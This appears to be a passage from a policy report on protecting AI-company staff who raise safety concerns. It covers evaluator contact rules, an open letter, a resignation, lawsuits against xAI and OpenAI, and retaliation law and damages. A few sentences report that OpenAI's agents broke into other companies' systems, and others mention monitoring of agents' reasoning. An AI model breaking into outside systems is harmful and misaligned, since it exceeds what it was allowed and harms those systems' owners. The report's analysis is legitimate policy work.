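5. Before dismissing or disciplining someone over contact with an evaluator, the company gives them written reasons that name the rule, the date and the information. They have five working days to reply, on full pay, and a person outside their chain of command decides. The company can suspend their access to secrets in the meantime.
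6. None of this limits what staff may tell a government body or their own lawyer.

In a hypothetical case, an outside evaluator asks her contact at an AI company whether a new model's design makes its reasoning harder to follow. Because the question concerns a design, he logs it and asks for approval. The next day, the approver lets him describe the effect on monitoring but not send the design diagram. Three weeks later, a newspaper prints the diagram. The security team sees in the log that he sent only the description and moves on to the other people who had access to the diagram. He could still have leaked it some other way, but the company has no reason to start by searching his personal phone.

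The same protocol would have produced a record of what Korbak told METR and when. Balesni's work would have needed its own entry, because he was talking to several companies and safety groups about a shared commitment rather than helping one evaluator with one project. The approver could have checked his edited materials before he sent them, and the list of contacts would have shown whether Greenblatt was included. Wang's case is different because it was about an inbox. A dated request to the IT department, and a rule requiring it to remove access within a day, would have shown whether her account was right.

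The protocol has drawbacks. If an evaluation raises 40 doubtful questions a month and each takes 20 minutes to answer, the approver spends about 13 hours a month answering them. Staff may also fear that managers will search the log for critics. The compliance officer should hold the log, the evaluator should keep a copy, and anyone who opens it should have to record a reason.

A company could also obey every rule and still keep its evaluators ignorant, by naming contacts who know little or refusing most requests. The evaluator should publish how many requests the company refused and how many it answered late. A board should ask questions if approvals take longer after a critical report, or if the company replaces a contact whom the evaluator found helpful. It is also a warning sign if staff go silent in interviews, particularly soon after a dismissal. METR published its report on OpenAI's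 agent monitoring on 22 October, three weeks after the company dismissed Korbak, but it had done the work in the summer, before the dismissal. The next investigation will be a better test of whether OpenAI's staff still speak freely.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Staff can raise some concerns publicly without revealing confidential information. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees, including 394 at OpenAI, published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Wang had coined the term "pacing". The signatories wanted to be able to slow the most advanced work so that safety research could catch up.

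So many signatures give each signatory some protection. If a company dismissed five of the 394 signatories at random, each would have about a 1.3% chance of losing their job. Five would be nearly half of the eleven current and former OpenAI staff who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024. The comparison is crude, because a company can't dismiss former staff and would probably pick the organisers, but it helps to explain why people will sign a long list but not a short one.

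Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the 2024 letter for offering few details. Any letter that withholds confidential information has this weakness, since readers can't check an accusation without the evidence. The weakness mattered less in July 2026 because the signatories were asking for a policy, and their number was evidence that the worry was common among people who build these systems.

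Executives adopted the letter's word "pace". In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a policy essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It is harder to credit the letter with changing what companies or governments did. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, but it had just discovered that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and it would probably have paused without the letter. The White House Accord, signed two months later, does not limit the speed of development.

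### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic after four months, and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. He gave up his equity, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere but has no bearing on whether he was right. Four months is a short time to learn how a company handles risk, but his claim was about what his colleagues believed, and several of them confirmed it, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic and publicly made similar statements.

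Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session, and Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI. But Solender found that House leaders showed no sign of urgency, with only four sitting days left before the election. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them.

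Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, also invited Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Straits Times reported that three of the four companies agreed to attend after her office warned that it could subpoena them, and that the council did subpoena SpaceX's AI unit, which had not responded. Coxon's resignation drew attention to the hearing, but the council's subpoena power did more to get the companies to attend. One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a report.

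Coxon's influence is hard to measure because much else happened in the same weeks. Altman promised evaluators wider access four days after Coxon's post, but he was following Anthropic, and OpenAI was under pressure over its agents' attacks on outside systems. According to NPR, the Hugging Face breach contributed to Coxon's decision to resign. It also alarmed lawmakers, so some of them might have called for action even if he had stayed.

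Resigning is a better way to give a general warning than to report a specific problem. An employee who knows of a particular flaw can't describe it in public without risking a lawsuit, and once she has left she can't check whether the company fixed it. She would usually do more good by reporting it to a regulator while she still has the job. If she does resign, she should first ask a lawyer to read her agreements, and prepare a statement that relies only on published facts and her own opinions.

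## Proving retaliation and repairing the loss

When a company dismisses an employee who has raised a risk, it nearly always gives another reason. To win a retaliation claim, the employee has to show that the law protects her report, that the people who punished her knew about it, and that it contributed to the punishment. The company then defends its stated reason, and a court or agency decides who is right and what she should receive.

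### A claim from report to dismissal

Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on the safety of xAI's chatbot Grok, sued the company in a California state court on 9 June 2026. His complaint, *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026), gives only his side. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* noted that no court had tested his claims and that xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, had not immediately commented.

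Kim says he began complaining in December 2024 that xAI put too little into safety, and later complained that Grok could help people make bombs or bioweapons. In August 2025 he sent the legal department a written report on racial discrimination in the model. That report is probably his best evidence, because it has a date and named recipients, whereas xAI could dispute what he said in conversation. California's general whistleblower statute requires a report of a violation of law, and the company may also argue that he was only asking for better safety work.

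Next, Kim has to show that the people who decided to dismiss him knew about his reports. He says his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, received a copy of the written report and had heard many of his complaints in person. This step is harder for someone who used an anonymous channel, because she may have to give up her anonymity to prove that the company knew who she was.

Ba dismissed Kim on Monday 15 September 2025, the week Kim planned to present his safety project to xAI's leaders. Kim had briefed Elon Musk on the project the previous Friday. The timing suggests retaliation, and the complaint also alleges that Ba made remarks such as "AI safety is useless."

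Kim says Ba explained the dismissal by saying the project was "not working out". Kim phoned xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected to the dismissal. Kim says Hendrycks told him later that night that Ba had kept changing his reason. If Hendrycks testifies to this, it could matter a great deal, because managers who have a sound reason for a dismissal seldom change it.

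The complaint also alleges that xAI dismissed Kim partly to stop his equity from vesting. This second motive weakens his case less than it would many other employment claims, because a California whistleblower has to show only that the report was one of the reasons for the dismissal.

### Where to file, and by when

Kim sued 267 days after his dismissal. That was in time under California law, but he would have missed the first deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley or the proposed federal act.

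| Law | Where the claim starts | Deadline | Route to a jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | State court, or the state Labor Commissioner | Generally three years for court, one year for the Commissioner | Direct |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | US Labor Department | 180 days | Federal court, if the department has made no final decision after 180 days |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | US Labor Department | Apparently 90 days | Federal court, on the same condition |

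The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates these complaints. Either side can then ask an administrative law judge for a fresh hearing, and can appeal the decision to a review board and then to a federal court. OSHA (2025) describes this process for a similar law on money laundering.

Under the proposed act, an employee could easily miss a 90-day deadline and lose her claim. The U.S. Senate text allows up to six years for a court action, but she can go to court only after complaining to the Labor Department. The bill borrows the procedures for that complaint from an aviation safety law, which gives employees 90 days to file (OSHA, 2003).

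The time limits for going to court are also unclear. The bill bars employees from suing more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after they learned the key facts. Gitau and colleagues read this as whichever date is later, but the bill does not specify that, and a company could argue that the earlier date applies. Congress could fix both problems by writing one filing deadline into the bill and specifying which court deadline applies.

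The filing period generally starts when the company tells an employee of its decision, not on her last day at work. If a company gives her notice on 1 March and keeps her on the payroll until 31 May, a 90-day filing period ends on 30 May, while she is still an employee.

She should also check whether she has signed an arbitration agreement. It may require her to take a California claim to a private arbitrator, but it can't require that for a Sarbanes-Oxley claim.

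### Who has to prove what

In an ordinary federal retaliation claim, an employee who complained of race discrimination, for example, must prove that she would have kept her job if she had not complained. Sarbanes-Oxley, section 1102.5, SB 53 and the proposed federal act use a two-step test that is easier for the employee. She first shows that her report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer then loses unless it proves, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report.

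Suppose a jury is sure that an evaluator's report played some part in her dismissal, but the company also had complaints about her work. The result depends on how likely the jury thinks it is that the company would have dismissed her anyway. Courts don't put a number on clear and convincing evidence, so the table uses an assumed threshold of 75%.

| Chance of dismissal without the report | Ordinary claim | Contributing-factor claim |
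|---|---|---|
| 40% | She wins | She wins |
| 60% | She loses | She wins |
| 90% | She loses | She loses |

California's Supreme Court applied the easier test in 2022, in a case against the paint manufacturer PPG. Wallen Lawson said PPG had fired him for reporting a supervisor's scheme to spoil slow-selling paint by tinting it the wrong colour. PPG said he had missed his sales targets. A federal judge had ruled against Lawson because he could not show that this reason was a pretext. The Supreme Court held that he did not have to, because a company can have a genuine complaint about someone's work and still punish them for making a report.

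### The dismissal after the adult-content objection

TechSpot reports that Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had spoken out against an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which Sam Altman announced in October 2025. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* reports that OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, and said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

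She does not appear to have sued, and the public has seen almost none of the evidence. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost no one can prove the dismissal was retaliation. That is true of outsiders, but a court could order OpenAI to hand over records that would help show whether it was.

| Evidence | Would support OpenAI's account | Would support retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague's complaint | He made it before she opposed the launch | He made it afterwards, at a manager's suggestion |
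| The investigation | Investigators heard her and the witnesses before reaching a view | Executives had decided to remove her before it began |
| The people who decided | They did not know of her objection | They had argued with her about the launch |
| Comparable cases | OpenAI dismissed other executives over similar findings | Other executives received a warning |
| Internal messages | Executives discussed the colleague's complaint | Executives discussed her opposition |

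The comparable cases may be the most useful evidence, because both explanations could be partly true. A colleague might have complained sincerely, and executives might have treated the complaint more severely because they were tired of her objections. In that case, the two-step test would require OpenAI to show that it would have dismissed her over the complaint alone.

OpenAI has fair reasons for not publishing its file. The colleague is entitled to privacy, and the law protects him from retaliation for complaining. A company that ignored his complaint because the accused executive had raised safety concerns could face a claim from him. An independent director could still read the file and tell the board whether the punishment matched earlier cases.

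Beiermeister would also have to show that California law protected her objection. It would not protect opposition to a lawful product on grounds of taste or strategy. Sayidali and colleagues say she had raised child-safety concerns, which could qualify if she reasonably believed the launch would break a law protecting children.

### Should the law presume retaliation for 90 days?

Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence. The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which also covers reports protected by section 1102.5. That may be why Kim sued under both sections. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add the same presumption to the federal bill.

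Employers can object that this shields poor performers. An engineer who expects a bad review could report a concern the day before, and her manager might then hesitate to dismiss her. Keeping poor performers can harm safety as well as profits, because a careless evaluator may miss a danger. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, notes that the federal bill would not protect intentionally false or bad-faith disclosures. But a self-interested report can still be true, and Ganz and Koch want the law to protect reports regardless of motive.

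Suppose 200 employees report concerns in a year at a company that dismisses 4% of its staff each year for unrelated reasons. About two of the 200, or 1%, would lose their jobs within 90 days of reporting even if nobody retaliated. If managers also dismissed six people in retaliation within that time, the presumption of retaliation would cover eight dismissals and be wrong about two. The company could defend those two with reviews and warnings dated before the reports, which a competent manager should have anyway.

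The presumption also changes less than either side may expect. Close timing already helps an employee show that her report was a contributing factor, and the employer already has a heavy burden at the second step. The presumption mainly helps employees who have little evidence besides the dates.

A more serious weakness is that a manager can wait until day 91 to retaliate. Refresher grants and share sales usually happen less often than every 90 days, so much financial punishment would fall outside the period. Extending the period to a year would cover more of that punishment, but it would also cover about eight unrelated dismissals in the example instead of two.

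A board can itself look for slower retaliation. If four of the 40 people who raised concerns last year lost their jobs, compared with 3% of other staff, the chance of four or more dismissals by coincidence is only about 3%. The board should then have someone outside management read all four files.

### How claims fare

The Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims. Richard Moberly, a law professor who studied the first three years of decisions, found that employees won 3.6% of cases at OSHA and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative law judge.

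These figures are a poor guide to an AI employee's chances today. Many early claims failed because of a gap in coverage for employees of subsidiaries, which Congress has since closed. The success rates also leave out settlements, through which many employees get something. But OSHA has continued to uphold only a few percent of complaints, so an employee is unlikely to get a quick official finding in her favour. No claim by an AI employee dismissed over safety warnings seems to have reached a verdict yet, so lawyers have little to guide their advice to the next one.

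Claims also take a long time. OSHA is supposed to investigate within 60 days but often takes far longer, and a federal civil case that reaches trial typically takes around three years. Appeals can add many more years. The bank UBS fired the analyst Trevor Murray in 2012 after he complained that its traders were pressing him to slant his research. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not considered whether UBS meant to retaliate.

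In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Murray did not have to prove retaliatory intent. The appeals court threw out the verdict again in 2025, this time because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect" the decision. Murray then faced a new trial, thirteen years after his dismissal.

Delays like this pressure employees to settle. An employee with a 40% chance of winning $1.6 million in three years has an expected award of $640,000, before legal costs. If the company offers $500,000 now, she may sensibly accept, particularly if she has no income. But a settlement usually leaves the facts in dispute, and her former colleagues may never learn whether the company punished her for the report.

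### Working out the loss

Suppose a company dismisses an evaluator who earns $400,000 a year and has $2 million of equity due to vest over the next two years. If she is out of work for those two years, she loses $800,000 in salary and $2 million in equity. Sarbanes-Oxley provides for back pay, and the proposed federal act would double it. How much she recovers depends mainly on whether the court counts the equity.

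| What the court awards | Amount | Share of her $2.8 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $0.8 million | 29% |
| Salary, doubled | $1.6 million | 57% |
| Salary, doubled, plus the equity | $3.6 million | 129% |
| Salary and equity, both doubled | $5.6 million | 200% |

Courts have sometimes awarded lost equity as damages, but Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have also called such losses speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to state that its doubled back pay includes equity.

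Even typical AI staff would gain little from double back pay if a court counted only cash. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which the median engineer at Anthropic earned about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. Doubling the cash portion gives 86% to 112% of total pay, so the engineer would recover roughly what they had lost.

A company could fairly object that doubling the equity might produce a windfall. If the evaluator's shares tripled in value to $6 million before the judgment, the doubled award for them would be $12 million. The court could avoid guessing at a price by ordering the company to deliver the shares she would have earned. She would then be in the same position as colleagues who stayed, whether the price had risen or fallen.

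Her award will be smaller if she finds other work, and she is expected to look for it. If she takes a $250,000 job after six months, her lost salary over the two years falls to $425,000, made up of $200,000 for the first six months and $225,000 for the remaining 18. Doubling that gives $850,000. An employee should keep a record of her job applications, because the company may argue that she could have found work sooner.

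California law also allows damages for emotional distress and, if the employer acted maliciously, punitive damages. Kim is asking for both, along with his lost pay and legal fees.

### Fines, criminal penalties and early reinstatement

Back pay alone may not deter a large company from retaliating. Suppose dismissing a critic keeps a launch on schedule and saves the company $20 million. If she has a 40% chance of winning $1.6 million, the company's expected cost is $640,000. California can add a penalty of up to $10,000, payable to the employee, but this barely changes the total.

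Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million. That would raise the expected cost in the example to 0.4 × $51.6m = $20.6m, slightly more than the company saved. However, regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a $5 million fine would raise the expected cost to only $2.6 million.

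Revenue is also a poor measure of some AI companies' size. A new developer that investors value at $10 billion might have sales of only $50 million, so its maximum fine would be $500,000. Congress could set a fixed alternative for such companies, such as $10 million, and apply whichever limit was higher.

Criminal penalties put managers who retaliate at risk, not just the company's shareholders. Sarbanes-Oxley already allows up to ten years in prison for retaliating against someone who gave law enforcement truthful information about a federal crime. For deliberate retaliation under the AI bill, Gitau and colleagues propose up to one year in prison, or up to five if the employee had disclosed a serious public danger. They expect few prosecutions and rely mainly on the threat of them to deter retaliation.

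That threat might stop an executive who would treat a fine as a business cost. But it could also make managers afraid to discipline anyone who had ever filed a report, which is a stronger form of the objection about poor performers. Prosecutors would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, so an honest manager would be unlikely to be convicted, though an investigation alone could be frightening.

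Early reinstatement restores the employee's job before the final decision, so she has an income while she waits, which neither kind of penalty provides. SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order, which stays in force while the company appeals. OSHA can order reinstatement under Sarbanes-Oxley after its investigation, but federal courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such an order. Miners have stronger protection, because federal law requires their temporary reinstatement unless the complaint is frivolous.

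An AI company may reasonably refuse to give someone it distrusts access to unreleased models. It could instead keep her on paid leave, with her shares still vesting and her visa sponsorship in place. Eighteen months of leave for the evaluator in the example would cost the company $600,000 in salary plus equity, and the company might later prove that it was right to dismiss her. Judges should therefore look at the evidence before making the order and set an early trial date. With those safeguards, early reinstatement would do more for an employee than a large fine that the company pays to the government years later.

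### What money cannot repair

An employee who is fired while on an H-1B visa may have to leave the country long before a court decides her case. She generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, but under the proposed federal act she would have to give the Labor Department 180 days to act on her complaint before she could go to court. Even if she won her case from abroad, she might have lost years of progress towards permanent residence.

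Gitau and colleagues would count the withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation and let the employee stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. She would need documents showing the disclosure and what the employer did next, which should discourage people from filing a claim just to extend their stay. Ganz and Koch would instead require reasonable cause to believe that the wrongdoing she reported had occurred. Their test is too strict, because it could exclude someone whose employer punished her for reporting a danger she was honestly mistaken about.

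Damage to an employee's reputation can also outlast a legal victory. Anyone who looks up Beiermeister will find an accusation of sex discrimination, and OpenAI has publicly accused the three researchers it dismissed in October of mishandling sensitive information. If such an accusation proves false, a settlement should include money, a public correction and an agreed reference for future employers. A company that still believes its accusation will refuse to retract it, so some employees will have to choose between accepting a quick payment and trying to clear their name in court.

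Even after a public correction, a whistleblower may not find another job in a field with only a handful of employers. The proposed act would forbid employers from blacklisting her, but she could seldom prove why a rival company had not answered her application. An evaluator's skills would also be out of date after two years without access to unreleased models. Research grants and temporary posts at public testing institutes could help her keep working during the case.

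Reinstatement can come too late for an employee to resume the same work. Kim asked Musk for his job back on the night of his dismissal and says he received no reply. According to his complaint, most of xAI's safety team has since left, so few of his old colleagues would be there if he returned.
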